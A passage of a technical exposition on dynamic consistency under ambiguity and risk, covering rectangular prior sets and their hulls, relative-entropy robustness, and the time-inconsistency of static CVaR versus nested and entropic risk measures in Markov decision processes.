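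The harder half of the proof derives rectangularity from the axioms. If two plans pay the same today and have equal values after every observation, dynamic consistency makes the agent indifferent between them today. The value today of future payoffs is therefore an increasing function of next period's values alone. The Gilboa–Schmeidler conditions imply that this function scales with those values, rises one for one when a sure amount is added to them, and is concave. Only a minimum of expectations over some set of one-step-ahead beliefs has all these properties. Epstein and Schneider identify this set as $\mathcal P_t^{+1}(\omega)$ by considering plans whose payoffs are fully determined by the next observation. The agent's ranking at date $t$ can then be represented either by $\mathcal P_t(\omega)$ or by the set of all combinations on the right-hand side of the definition of rectangularity.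 These two sets must be equal, because a maxmin agent's ranking determines its closed and convex set of beliefs uniquely.

### The rectangular hull of the urn

Any prior set has a rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. To build the hull, take the one-step-ahead beliefs at each point of the tree and combine them by backward recursion. Begin at the last observations, form every combination there, and use the results as the later beliefs one step earlier. For a single announcement with possible results $E_1,\dots,E_n$, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022), in *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*, write the hull as

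$$\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^n P_0(E_i)\,P_i(\cdot\mid E_i)\;:\;P_0,P_1,\dots,P_n\in\mathcal P\Big\}.$$

The prior $P_0$ supplies the probabilities of the results, and a separate prior $P_i$ supplies the beliefs after each of them.

In the urn with 15 to 45 blue balls, the probability $a$ of hearing "not green" lies between 1/2 and 5/6, and the probability $q$ of red given "not green" lies between 2/5 and 2/3. In the original set, $a$ determines $q$, because $aq$, the overall probability of red, must equal 1/3. In the hull, $a$ and $q$ vary independently, and red, blue and green have probabilities $aq$, $a(1-q)$ and $1-a$.

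Bet $f$, which pays on red or green, wins with probability $1-a(1-q)$. The minimum is 1/2, at $a=5/6$ and $q=2/5$. Bet $g$, which pays on blue or green, wins with probability $1-aq$. The minimum is 4/9, at $a=5/6$ and $q=2/3$.

| | Original prior set | Rectangular hull |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ before the announcement | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $g$ before the announcement | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| $f$ after "not green" | 2/5 | 2/5 |
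| $g$ after "not green" | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A bet on red alone, before the announcement | 1/3 | 1/5 |

The values after the announcement are the same for both sets, because the hull has the same updated beliefs as the original. Using the hull reverses the bettor's ranking before the announcement, so she prefers $f$ from the start. This restores consistency, but she loses the Ellsberg preference for the bet whose odds she knows.

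The worst case for $g$ in the hull is an urn with 50 red, 25 blue and 15 green balls, even though the bettor knows that exactly 30 balls are red. In the hull, the number of red balls ranges from 18 to 50, while the ranges for blue and green stay at 15 to 45. A bet on red has no ambiguity, since she knows that red has probability 1/3, but she would sell a ticket that pays 1 on red for any price above 1/5 (last row of the table).

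Replacing a set of probabilities with its hull does not always lower a plan's maxmin value. The farmer's four plans have the same maxmin values in the hull as in her original set, because her second model already gave the lower probability at every step.

### A coin tossed twice

A simple example shows the kind of knowledge the hull discards. A coin has a fixed probability of heads, $\theta$, and the agent knows only that $\theta$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The coin is tossed twice, and the agent sees the first result before the second toss. One bet pays 1 if the two results differ.

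The results differ with probability $2\theta(1-\theta)$, which is 0.5 for a fair coin and 0.48 at either end of the range. The bet is therefore worth 0.48 to a maxmin agent, who prefers it to a sure 0.45. After the first toss, the bet wins only if the second toss gives the opposite result, which has a worst-case probability of 0.4 (at $\theta=0.6$ after heads and at $\theta=0.4$ after tails). So however the first toss lands, she will want to exchange the bet for the sure 0.45 she turned down.

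In the hull, the probability of heads on the first toss, the probability of heads after heads and the probability of heads after tails are three separate numbers, each between 0.4 and 0.6. Call them $\theta_0$, $\theta_H$ and $\theta_T$. The results differ with probability

$$\theta_0(1-\theta_H)+(1-\theta_0)\,\theta_T,$$

which ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent who uses the hull takes the sure 0.45 at the start and never regrets it. The worst case has $\theta_H=0.6$ and $\theta_T=0.4$, so that the coin tends to repeat whichever side came up first. No coin with a fixed bias does this. The agent gives up the bet although every bias she thinks possible makes it worth at least 0.48. (Adding mixtures of the biases to the original set, to make it convex, changes none of these numbers.)

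The same rectangular set would be reasonable for a different process. Epstein and Schneider describe an "ambiguous random walk" that moves up or down by one at each step. At every step, the agent thinks that the probability of an upward move lies between $(1-\kappa)/2$ and $(1+\kappa)/2$, where $\kappa$ measures the ambiguity. With $\kappa=0.2$ and two steps, this gives the hull of the coin. If nothing connects the unknown probabilities at different steps, rectangularity discards none of the agent's knowledge. Epstein and Schneider think that this case is typical of dynamic models in macroeconomics and finance, where modellers usually describe beliefs one step at a time. Their models also allow the one-step range to depend on the past, for example by widening after a large forecast error.

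The same difficulty arises in the smooth ambiguity model, where the agent puts a probability on each prior and averages a concave function of the expected utilities. Differences in expected utility across the priors therefore lower the value of a plan, but not all the way to the worst case. Suppose such an agent thinks that $\theta$ is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. The bet is worth 0.48 under both biases, so she values it at 0.48. After either first result, Bayes' rule leaves the average at 0.48, but the two biases now give 0.6 and 0.4, so she values the bet at less than 0.48. She too may then sell it at a price that she refused before the first result. Later theorists have proposed a generalized rectangularity, which extends the condition to recursive preferences outside the maxmin class.

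### The order of the news

Rectangularity depends on the filtration as well as on the prior set. Suppose the bettor will first hear whether the ball is red, instead of whether it is green. Her one-step-ahead probability of red is exactly 1/3, and after "not red" her probability of blue ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. Her original set already contains every combination of these, so it is rectangular for this order of news. Epstein and Schneider point out that the hull built for news about green is not rectangular for this order.

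Each distribution can be drawn as a point in a triangle with one corner for each colour, closer to a corner the more likely that colour is. The distributions that give green a fixed probability lie on a line parallel to the side opposite the green corner. Those that give red a fixed probability after "not green" lie on a ray from the green corner. A set that is rectangular for news about green is a four-sided region between two such lines and two such rays. The bettor's original set is a line segment that cuts across this region. If the news is about red, the lines run parallel to the side opposite the red corner, and her segment lies along one of them.

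So an agent cannot make its beliefs rectangular once and for all. It has to know what it will learn and when, and it may need a different rectangular hull if it learns things in a different order.

Lim finds that the robust Bayesian literature in statistics often overlooks that rectangularity depends on the order in which the agent learns things. Statisticians commonly combine a set of priors over an unknown parameter with one known model of how the parameter generates data. The resulting set of joint distributions is rectangular if the agent learns the parameter first and the data second. In practice the agent sees the data first, and the set need not be rectangular for that order. Drawing on a 2018 result by Ellis, Lim adds that if every value of the data is possible under every value of the parameter, such a set can be rectangular for both orders only if it comes from a single prior.

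Lim also shows that the hull may grow as the data become more informative. Suppose the official who must approve or reject a policy believes that its average effect in the target population is 0, and the data now report the sign of the effect in the study population correctly with probability $p$. Always approving ignores the data, but its worst-case value over the hull still depends on $p$. The value is $1-2p$, which is 0 if the data are pure noise, −0.5 if they are right three times in four, and −1 if they are always right.

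Lim proves that the hull leaves beliefs about the parameter unchanged exactly when all the priors in the set agree on the probabilities of whatever the data can help to identify, and beliefs about the rest vary separately for each identified value. The official's set does not meet this condition because the requirement of a zero average effect links the beliefs about one study result to the beliefs about the other. If the official drops that requirement and allows any distribution of the target effect within 1 of the study effect, the set meets the condition. Lim is willing to call the hull more conservative in such a case, because it only lets beliefs about the unidentified part vary with the data. Lim does not accept caution as a justification for using the hull when it also adds priors that the agent had ruled out.

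### The dispute over relative-entropy sets

Rectangularity met a rival in the work of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control theory from engineering into economics. Their agent has a reference model $P$ and fears that it is slightly wrong. As Epstein and Schneider set out the approach, the agent considers every distribution within a given distance of the reference:

$$\{Q: d(Q,P)\le r\},\qquad d(Q,P)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\beta^t E_Q\big[\log (dQ_t/dP_t)\big].$$

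Here $Q_t$ and $P_t$ are the distributions restricted to what the agent will know at date $t$. The distance is a form of relative entropy, which measures how easily one could tell $Q$ from $P$ using data.

Such a set is not rectangular, because a single limit applies to all the branches together. This is easiest to see for two tosses of a coin that is fair under the reference model, with the ordinary relative entropy of the two results in place of the discounted sum. Moving the probability of heads on one toss from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.02 to the relative entropy. If that amount is the limit, a distribution in the set may use 0.6 for the first toss and leave the second fair, or leave the first fair and use 0.6 for the second, whatever the first result. The hull contains the distribution that uses 0.6 for both tosses, which has a relative entropy of twice the limit.

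Hansen and Sargent's agent avoids changing its mind by updating in an unusual way. It first finds its best plan and the distribution $Q^*$ that is worst for this plan. At each later point, it measures how far $Q^*$ departs from the reference model in the rest of the tree, and only considers distributions within that distance. If $Q^*$ departs from the reference only at the first toss, the agent trusts the reference model from then on. $Q^*$, conditioned on what has happened so far, always stays in the updated set and remains the worst case for the plan. The agent therefore carries out its plan and satisfies a restricted form of dynamic consistency, which only compares the chosen plan with its alternatives.

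Epstein and Schneider object that this agent's later choices depend on parts of the tree it can no longer reach. They imagine a consumer who decides how much to save under one of two sets of prices, which differ only in an event that then fails to occur. In both cases the consumer reaches the same later date with the same wealth and faces the same prices from then on, so the feasible choices are identical. The consumer nevertheless chooses differently in the two cases, because the prices in the event that did not occur affected $Q^*$ and so the remaining budget. They also argue that it is not enough for the theory to explain why the agent sticks to one optimal plan, since an expected-utility maximiser who believes $Q^*$ would stick to it as well. Economists therefore need another reason to prefer a set of models, such as Ellsberg-type choices.

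Epstein and Schneider's objection is accurate, but it applies to any agent who keeps both the Ellsberg preferences and the plan. The bettor who stays with blue after "not green" also has to remember what green would have paid. The restricted form of consistency is enough for an economist who only wants to describe someone solving one planning problem and then following the solution, as Epstein and Schneider accept. Their objection matters when the economist wants to predict how behaviour changes from one problem to another.

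Epstein and Schneider also respond to the objection that their own theory excludes a natural set of models. They reply that the set of models an agent thinks possible need not be the set that represents its preferences, which also reflects how the agent reasons, including its use of backward induction. An agent could start from the relative-entropy set, derive the one-step-ahead beliefs and rank plans using the hull. It could also place a separate relative-entropy limit on each one-step-ahead belief, which gives a rectangular set directly. Epstein and Schneider know of no intuitive choice that the hull would rule out, but they concede that they cannot prove none exists.

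This reply answers the objection that the agent must believe in urns with 50 red balls, but using the hull can still lead the agent to a worse choice. In the two-toss version with the shared budget, a bet that the results differ is worth 0.40 under the relative-entropy set and about 0.36 under its hull. An agent that uses the hull therefore takes a sure 0.38 over the bet, although the bet has a higher expected value under every model the agent thinks possible. The loss here is small, and perhaps few people have firm intuitions about it. With the coin of fixed bias, the loss is twice as large, and the knowledge behind the original set is much easier to state.

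### The hull as a prescription for panels of experts

Bastianello and colleagues go further and recommend the hull. They consider a policymaker with a panel of experts, each of whom has a probability distribution over scenarios. If all the experts rank one policy above another, so does the policymaker. If they disagree, the policymaker follows the precautionary principle, here the maxmin rule over the experts' distributions. When new information will arrive later, this procedure can lead to the same regret as in the urn example. Their leading example uses the urn's numbers, with low, medium and high climate sensitivity in place of red, blue and green.

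Their remedy is to add imaginary experts to the panel, subject to three requirements on the unanimity ranking. The new panel may agree only on rankings that the old panel agreed on. After each piece of news, it must still agree on everything the old panel would then have agreed on. It must also keep the old panel's unanimous rankings of policies whose outcomes depend only on the news. Among the panels that meet these requirements, the policymaker chooses the one that agrees on the least. Bastianello and colleagues prove that this panel is the rectangular hull of the original one. Each new expert takes the probabilities of the news from one old expert and the beliefs after each piece of news from others.

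They acknowledge that relying on a single expert would also remove the inconsistency, but they prefer several opinions when there is no objective way to pick the best expert. The argument gives a clear reason for choosing the hull over other rectangular sets, such as the set of all distributions, which would ignore the experts. But it depends on treating dynamic inconsistency as a failure of rationality, and it leaves open whether a policymaker who trusts the original panel would want the larger one.

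Another of their examples, about a pandemic, shows how much the enlarged panel can differ from the real one. A virus is deadly with probability 1/3, and is otherwise a false alarm or an ordinary flu. The experts' probabilities for a false alarm range from 1/90 to 59/90. The government becomes popular only if it locks down when the virus is deadly or stays open when the virus is not deadly. Every expert therefore gives staying open a 2/3 chance of making the government popular and a lockdown a 1/3 chance. The government will learn whether the virus is the flu.

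Their formula for the hull gives a probability of "not flu" between 31/90 and 89/90, and a probability of a deadly virus given "not flu" between 30/89 and 30/31. In the worst case, a lockdown succeeds with probability 0.12 and staying open with probability 0.04. If the government has to commit to one of the two now, the maxmin rule over the hull therefore selects a lockdown, although the real experts unanimously advise staying open. The three requirements do not prevent this, because they only restrict what the enlarged panel agrees on, and its members no longer agree about this choice. The extra pessimism is hard to defend if the government cannot act on the news.

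### Inventory problems that need no hull

The theorem requires consistency for every pair of plans, but a planner with one problem to solve may need much less. In *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints*, Xin and Goldberg (2013) study a manager who orders stock in each of several periods and pays for unsold stock and for unmet demand. The manager knows only the mean, variance and possible range of demand in each period, and that demand is independent across periods. The set of distributions that fit this information is generally not rectangular, because independence forces the worst-case distribution for the second period to be the same whatever happened in the first, just as a fixed bias does for the coin. A rectangular counterpart would fix the mean and variance of each period's demand given the past, but would let the rest of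 the distribution depend on earlier demand.

Xin and Goldberg compare the policies that minimise the worst-case expected cost over the whole horizon with those the manager would choose by recomputing the worst case in every period. They use the term "weakly time consistent" if at least one policy is optimal in both ways, and "strongly time consistent" if every policy that is optimal at the outset is also optimal on recomputation. (Grünwald and Halpern use "weakly" for something else.)

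In one of their examples even weak consistency fails. The manager starts with 10 units. Demand in the first period is 1 or 3 with equal probability, which leaves 9 or 7 units. Demand in the second period has mean 8 and standard deviation 2. Ordering costs nothing, but each unit left over or short costs 2 in the first period and 1 in the second. The best policy at the outset is to order nothing in either case, for a worst-case expected cost of 18. But if the stock falls to 7 and the manager recomputes, ordering nothing has a worst-case expected cost of $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24, and ordering one unit lowers this to 2, so the manager departs from the original policy.

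The reason is that a hedge is lost, as in the urn example. Before first-period demand is known, stocks of 9 and 7 lie on either side of the mean, and a demand distribution that is bad for one is less bad for the other. Raising the 7 to 8 weakens this hedge and increases the worst-case cost at the outset from 18 to about 18.06. Once first-period demand is known, the other stock level no longer matters. A manager who recomputes in every period faces a total cost of $17+\sqrt5/2$, or about 18.12.

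Xin and Goldberg also find conditions under which no such conflict arises. Each period has a target, which is the stock level that would be best if that period stood alone, after adjusting the ordering cost for what a leftover unit saves later. If these targets never fall over time and the initial stock is no higher than the first target, the problem is weakly time consistent. The manager can then always order up to the target, so past demand has no effect on the position from which the next period begins. In the example, the initial stock of 10 is far above any sensible target for a demand of at most 3.

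Strong consistency holds if demand is so variable, relative to its mean and to the costs, that a manager who starts with no stock does best never to hold any. Xin and Goldberg call this property very fragile, since small changes in the problem can destroy it. In another of their examples, strong consistency holds even though the worst-case cost at the outset differs from the cost with recomputation. The prior set in that example is not rectangular, but a manager who follows any policy that was optimal at the outset will have no reason to depart from it.

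## Why conditional value at risk is time-inconsistent

An agent who maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR) can later reject her own plan even if she knows every probability. Suppose $\alpha=1/2$, so she maximises the average of the worst half of outcomes. She faces a fair coin toss in which tails pays 10. After heads, she chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability.

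Before the toss, the plan to gamble pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 10 otherwise. Its worst half is split equally between 0 and 10, so the plan is worth 5. The plan to take the sure payment is worth 4, because its worst half is the whole heads branch, so she intends to gamble. Once the coin has landed heads, however, the gamble pays 0 with probability 1/2. Losing now makes up the entire worst half rather than half of it, so the gamble is worth 0 and she takes the 4.

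She cannot avoid this inconsistency by evaluating the choice differently after heads, for the same reason that Hanany and Klibanoff gave in the urn example. If tails pays 5 instead of 10, the worst half of the outcomes under the plan to gamble is a 1/4 probability of 0 and a 1/4 probability of 5, so the plan is worth 2.5. The plan to take the sure payment is still worth 4, so she now plans to take it. After heads, this problem is identical to the original one. An agent who ignores what tails would have paid must therefore rank the options the same way in both, and in one of them she will go against her plan.

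### One budget for the whole tree

The dual form of CVaR shows where the trouble comes from. At level 1/2, the distributions in the set behind it may make each outcome at most twice as likely as the reference distribution does. Let $a$ be the probability of heads and $b$ the probability of losing the gamble after heads. Both are 1/2 under the reference distribution. The set behind CVaR contains every pair with

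$$ab\le\tfrac12,\qquad a(1-b)\le\tfrac12.$$

The plan to gamble has expectation $10(1-ab)$, which is at least 5. An adversary who picks the distribution can make heads certain ($a = 1$), but then $b$ must be 1/2, or can make losing certain after heads ($b = 1$), but then $a$ can be at most 1/2. The set of distributions is not rectangular because the cap applies to both steps jointly, so the adversary can't choose $a$ and $b$ independently.

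In the rectangular hull, $a$ and $b$ range independently from 0 to 1. The hull therefore includes a distribution under which heads and losing are both certain, so the worst-case value of the plan to gamble is 0. Nested CVaR, which applies the same measure at each step, also gives 0. The gamble is worth 0 after heads, so at the root the agent faces 0 or 10 with equal chance, and the worst half of that is 0. The sure payment is worth 4 under both methods, so an agent who uses either will plan to take the 4 and then take it.

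Grand-Clément describes the same contrast for Markov decision processes. Let $\ell_k$ be the ratio of the adversary's transition probability to the reference one at the $k$-th step along a path of states. Static CVaR, which looks only at the total return, requires that

$$\ell_1\,\ell_2\cdots\ell_H\ \le\ \frac1\alpha$$

on every path, where $H$ is the number of steps. The adversary's probabilities may depend on the whole history, because what he has spent so far determines what he can still do. Nested CVaR replaces the limit on the product with a separate limit of $1/\alpha$ on each ratio.

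### Reapplying the level and updating the set

In the coin problem, the agent could re-evaluate the gamble after heads in two ways. She could update the reference distribution by Bayes' rule and apply CVaR at level 1/2 again, as above. Or she could update each distribution in the set over which CVaR takes the worst case, as she would with any other set of priors. Both methods give 0 here, but only because the gamble has two equally likely results.

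The difference appears if we work out the cap on the updated distributions. If $Q$ is in the set and $x$ is the observation, then

$$Q(\omega\mid x)\ \le\ \frac{P(\omega\mid x)}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Reapplying CVaR would give the cap without the last factor. Prior-by-prior updating keeps distributions under which $x$ was unlikely, and for these the last factor exceeds 1. If $P(x)\le 1-\alpha$, the outcomes outside $x$ can absorb nearly all the probability. The updated set then contains every distribution over the outcomes that remain possible, so the agent judges plans by their worst outcome alone. If $P(x)>1-\alpha$, she behaves as if she applied CVaR at level $1-(1-\alpha)/P(x)$, which is lower than $\alpha$ unless she was already certain of $x$. For example, an agent who starts at level 0.1 and learns an $x$ that had probability 0.95 drops to about 0.05.

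Suppose the gamble after heads is safer and pays 10 with probability 3/4. The sure payment is worth 4 by every method, and the gamble is worth the following:

| Value of the safer gamble | Tails pays 10 | Tails pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss, static CVaR | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| After heads, CVaR reapplied at level 1/2 | 5 | 5 |
| After heads, prior-by-prior updating | 0 | 0 |
| Before the toss, nested CVaR | 5 | 5 |
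| Before the toss, rectangular hull | 0 | 0 |

If tails pays 10, the agent plans to gamble. She keeps to this plan if she reapplies CVaR, but switches to the sure payment if she updates prior by prior. If tails pays 5, she plans to take the sure payment. She keeps to this plan if she updates prior by prior, but switches to the gamble if she reapplies CVaR. So a CVaR agent who changes her mind does not always become more cautious.

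The table also shows that nested CVaR can differ from the value over the hull, because its set of distributions excludes those that make heads unlikely and losing after heads very likely. Nested CVaR can also be less pessimistic than static CVaR. With 5 on tails, nested CVaR is 5 and static CVaR is 3.75. The value over the hull can never be higher than static CVaR, because the hull contains the original set.

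Reapplying the level seems more natural for an agent who knows the probabilities. Her set of distributions expresses her attitude to bad outcomes rather than hypotheses about the coin, so after heads she has little reason to keep considering a distribution that made heads unlikely.

### Nested risk measures

Nesting gives up static CVaR and builds the recursion into the criterion itself. The approach goes back to work by Ruszczyński and Shapiro in 2006, which Ruszczyński developed for Markov decision processes in 2010. In the version that Grand-Clément presents, a one-step risk measure $\rho$ takes the place of the expectation in the Bellman equation:

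$$v(s)=\max_a\ \rho\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big).$$

If $\rho$ is coherent, this is a robust MDP with an sa-rectangular uncertainty set, meaning that an adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. The agent can therefore plan backwards. With a finite horizon, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and time step.

A nested measure satisfies the weaker form of dynamic consistency, because the value today never falls when the values on the branches rise. Nested CVaR does not satisfy Epstein and Schneider's stronger form. In the coin problem, the worst half at the root is the heads branch, so raising the payment on tails from 10 to 12 does not change the value at the root. If the agent also had a choice after tails, a plan that wasted money there could be optimal at the root. Backward planning avoids such plans because it optimises at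 every point of the tree.

Nested CVaR can quickly become more pessimistic as the number of steps grows. Suppose a bet pays 0 if ten fair tosses all land heads, and 10 otherwise. Its static CVaR at level 1/2 is 9.98. To compute nested CVaR at the same level, the agent starts from the last toss. After nine heads the bet is worth 0, because the next toss loses half the time. After eight heads it is also worth 0, because the next toss leads half the time to a position worth 0. The same reasoning applies at each earlier toss, so the agent values the bet at 0 from the start, even though the chance of being paid 0 is only 1 in 1,024.

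She could use a milder level at each step. At a level of about 0.93, the tenth root of 1/2, the bet's nested CVaR is also 9.98. But no single level makes nested CVaR match static CVaR for every bet. If the bet instead pays 0 whenever the first toss lands heads, its static CVaR at level 1/2 is 0, while its nested CVaR at level 0.93 is 4.64.

This sensitivity to timing makes nested values hard to interpret. The plan to gamble in the coin problem pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 10 with probability 3/4. Its nested CVaR is 5 if a single draw settles the payoff but 0 if the agent learns the result in two stages, even though the final payoff has the same distribution. For a pension saver, static CVaR at level 1/2 is her average final wealth in the worst half of outcomes, but a nested value has no such simple interpretation in terms of final wealth.

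### Entropic risk and the theorem that singles it out

A criterion is law-invariant if its value depends only on the distribution of the final payoff. Static CVaR is law-invariant but not time-consistent. Nesting CVaR makes it time-consistent, but the result is no longer law-invariant. Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009 that, under fairly mild conditions, only one family of measures has both properties.

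Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, restate the theorem and give a new proof. It concerns a family of evaluations, one for each date, of bounded random payoffs. Translated from losses to gains, the conditions are these:

- *Monotonicity.* A payoff that is at least as high in every case never has a lower value.
- *Cash additivity.* Adding an amount the agent already knows raises the value by that amount.
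- *Normalisation.* A payoff of zero has value zero.
- *Relevance.* A loss on any event of positive probability, however small, makes the initial value negative if the payoff is otherwise zero.
- *Time consistency.* The value today of a payoff equals the value today of tomorrow's value of it. The term here refers to evaluations, not to whether a plan stays optimal.
- *Law invariance.* The initial value depends only on the distribution of the payoff.

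The theorem also assumes a standard filtered probability space, which is roughly one where each period brings a fresh draw from a continuous distribution. Kupper and Schachermayer worked with an infinite horizon, but Beiglböck and colleagues prove that two periods are enough. Any family that meets the conditions is of entropic type. For gains and a risk-averse agent, the entropic risk measure is

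$$\mathrm{ERM}_\lambda(Z)=-\frac1\lambda\log E\big[e^{-\lambda Z}\big],\qquad \lambda>0.$$

It approaches the expectation as $\lambda$ falls to 0 and the worst outcome as $\lambda$ grows. Grand-Clément notes that these two limits are the only coherent members of the family. CVaR is coherent, but at any level strictly between 0 and 1 it is neither of them. The theorem therefore implies that if the initial criterion is static CVaR, no later evaluations that satisfy the other conditions can be time-consistent with it, whether or not they reapply CVaR at the same level.

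Entropic risk avoids the conflict because maximising it is the same as maximising expected utility with the exponential utility function $-e^{-\lambda Z}$, and the law of iterated expectations applies to that expectation. In the original coin problem with $\lambda=0.05$, the plan to gamble is worth 6.99 before the toss and the plan to take the sure payment 6.78. After heads, the gamble is worth 4.38 and the sure payment 4. With $\lambda=0.1$, the agent prefers the sure payment both before the toss, by 6.56 to 6.43, and after heads, by 4 to 3.80. Her preference switches at the same value of $\lambda$, about 0.082, before and after the toss.

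The dual form of entropic risk gives the same result in terms of an adversary:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\lambda(Z)=\min_Q\Big\{E_Q[Z]+\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\Big\},$$

where KL is relative entropy. The adversary may choose any distribution that doesn't make impossible outcomes possible, but he pays for each unit of relative entropy. Relative entropy over the whole tree is the sum of the expected amounts at each step, so what he pays on one branch does not restrict him on another. A fixed limit on total relative entropy would bring the shared budget back. Grand-Clément shows that such a limit defines another coherent measure, entropic value at risk, whose set is not rectangular either.

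CVaR scales with the payoffs, so multiplying them all by 10 never changes its ranking of gambles. An agent who switches to entropic risk loses this property, which may have attracted her to CVaR. With an entropic risk aversion of $\lambda=0.05$, for example, she prefers the gamble on 0 or 10 to a sure 4, but she values a gamble on 0 or 100 at only 13.7 and would much rather have a sure 40. She also has to set her aversion per unit of payoff rather than a tail level.

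Beiglböck and colleagues argue that the theorem's version of law invariance is too strong because it ignores when the agent learns the outcome. They propose adapted law invariance, which lets the value depend on the payoff's distribution and on how information about the payoff arrives. Under a continuity condition, the time-consistent families with this property are exactly those that apply a law-invariant measure to the conditional distribution at each step. These families include nested CVaR. If the measures are coherent, each step takes the worst case over a set of weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels.

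This is a good reply to the complaint that nested measures depend on arbitrary features of the model, because they depend only on the probabilities and the order in which news arrives. But an agent who cares only about her final payoff has no obvious reason to value the same gamble at 5 or at 0 depending on how many announcements reveal its outcome, and adapted law invariance does not provide one.

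### Keeping the original target

An agent who wants to carry out the plan that is best under static CVaR can do so if she remembers enough. The method uses a formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, which in terms of gains is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_z\Big\{z-\frac1\alpha E\big[(z-Z)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $z$ is a target, and $(z-Z)^+$ is the amount by which the payoff falls short of it, or 0 if the payoff reaches the target. To find the best plan, the agent can find the plan with the lowest expected shortfall for each target, then pick the target and plan that together give the highest value. Minimizing expected shortfall for a fixed target is an ordinary expected-utility problem, so she can plan backwards.

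In the coin problem the best target is 10. The plan to gamble then has an expected shortfall of 2.5, which gives $10-2\times2.5=5$. After heads, if she still aims for 10, the gamble has an expected shortfall of 5 and the sure payment a shortfall of 6, so she gambles as planned. If she instead applies CVaR afresh after heads, she switches to the sure payment because she chooses a new target. The sure payment is worth 4 with a target of 4, while the gamble is worth 0 with any target from 0 to 10.

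When rewards arrive over time, the current state no longer tells the agent how far she is from the target. Bäuerle and Ott therefore added the accumulated reward to the state in 2011. An equivalent way to keep track is to store the part of the target that remains. After a reward $r$, a remaining target $z$ becomes

$$z'=\frac{z-r}{\gamma},$$

where division by the discount factor $\gamma$ expresses the target in the next period's units. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) gives this rule with the opposite sign for $z$ and notes that, on the enlarged state space, the agent can restrict its search to stationary policies. The general device is older. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey, traces it back at least to a 1977 paper on expected utility.

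Tracking the remaining target makes the problem larger. The target is a continuous variable even if the original MDP has finitely many states, and the agent has to repeat the search over targets for each initial risk level. In a finite-horizon version with costs between 0 and 1 per stage, *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) adds to the state an accumulated cost that can lie anywhere between 0 and $t$ after $t$ stages.

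The agent also gives up consequentialism, because her choice after heads depends on the payment on tails, which she can no longer receive. When tails pays 10, her target is 10 and she prefers the gamble after heads. If tails pays 5 instead, her best plan is to take the sure payment of 4. Any target from 4 to 5 gives that plan's value, and after heads she then prefers the 4.

### Why the risk level is not enough

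Engineers hoped for a more compact memory. Instead of the accumulated reward, the agent would store only her current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. The idea rests on a decomposition by Pflug and Pichler. If the first observation is a state $s$ with probability $p_s$, then for a fixed policy

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_\zeta\sum_s\zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(Z\mid s),$$

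where $\zeta$ ranges over probability distributions with $\zeta_s\le p_s/\alpha$. The adversary gives state $s$ the probability $\zeta_s$, and the agent's level there becomes $\alpha\zeta_s/p_s$. In the coin problem, one worst case for the plan to gamble puts all the weight on heads. The level then rises from 1/2 to 1, so after heads the agent compares means and prefers the gamble, 5 to 4.

In 2015, Chow and colleagues turned this into a planning method that treats the risk level as part of the state and chooses the best action for each combination of state and level. A single computation was supposed to yield optimal policies for every initial risk level. Many later papers adopted the method, including *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, which extended it to unknown models without a proof.

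Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can fail no matter how finely one divides the risk levels. In their counterexample, the risk level is 1/2 and the agent starts in one of two equally likely states. In the first state, she can choose a safe action that yields 0 or a risky action that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second state, she receives 10.

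With the safe action, the worst half is the whole first state, so CVaR is 0. With the risky action, the worst half contains all the −50 outcomes, which have a total probability of 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 comes from outcomes of 10, so CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the method returns 4.

The method overstates the value because it lets the agent respond to the adversary. If he puts a weight $\zeta$ on the first state, her level there is also $\zeta$. The risky action becomes more attractive as the level rises, and at 0.6 both actions are worth 0. If he raises the weight above 0.6, she switches to the risky action, and if he lowers it, the 10 in the second state counts for more. His best choice is therefore 0.6, which gives $0.6\times0+0.4\times10=4$. A real agent has to choose her policy first. Once she has chosen the safe action, the adversary can put all the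 weight on the first state, and she gets 0. The method replaces the maximum over policies of the minimum over $\zeta$ with the minimum over $\zeta$ of the maximum over policies, which can be higher.

The decomposition is correct for a fixed policy that does not depend on the level, and Hau and colleagues think this is why others missed the error. The method that stores accumulated reward avoids the error because the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula takes a maximum over targets, and the order of two maxima can be swapped. A similar decomposition of value at risk, the quantile itself, also works because it takes a maximum over levels. The error does not affect every problem. For example, the method by Chow and colleagues gives the correct value of 5 in the coin problem.

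Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to three requirements on the risk level that may contradict each other. The levels along each history must match the true worst case for the policy. At each step, the average of the next levels, weighted by the reference probabilities, must equal the current level. The policy must also choose the observed action at the level assigned to it. The method computes a policy's CVaR correctly if and only if some worst case and some assignment of levels meet all three requirements. Otherwise, it overestimates the CVaR.

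In the example above, the method finds a policy that takes the safe action at levels up to 0.6 and the risky action at higher levels. The agent reaches the first state at level 0.6 and takes the safe action. The true worst case for that behaviour puts all the weight on the first state, so the agent's level there should be 1. But at level 1 the policy takes the risky action. No level is consistent with both the policy's action and the worst case for that action, which explains the gap between 4 and 0.

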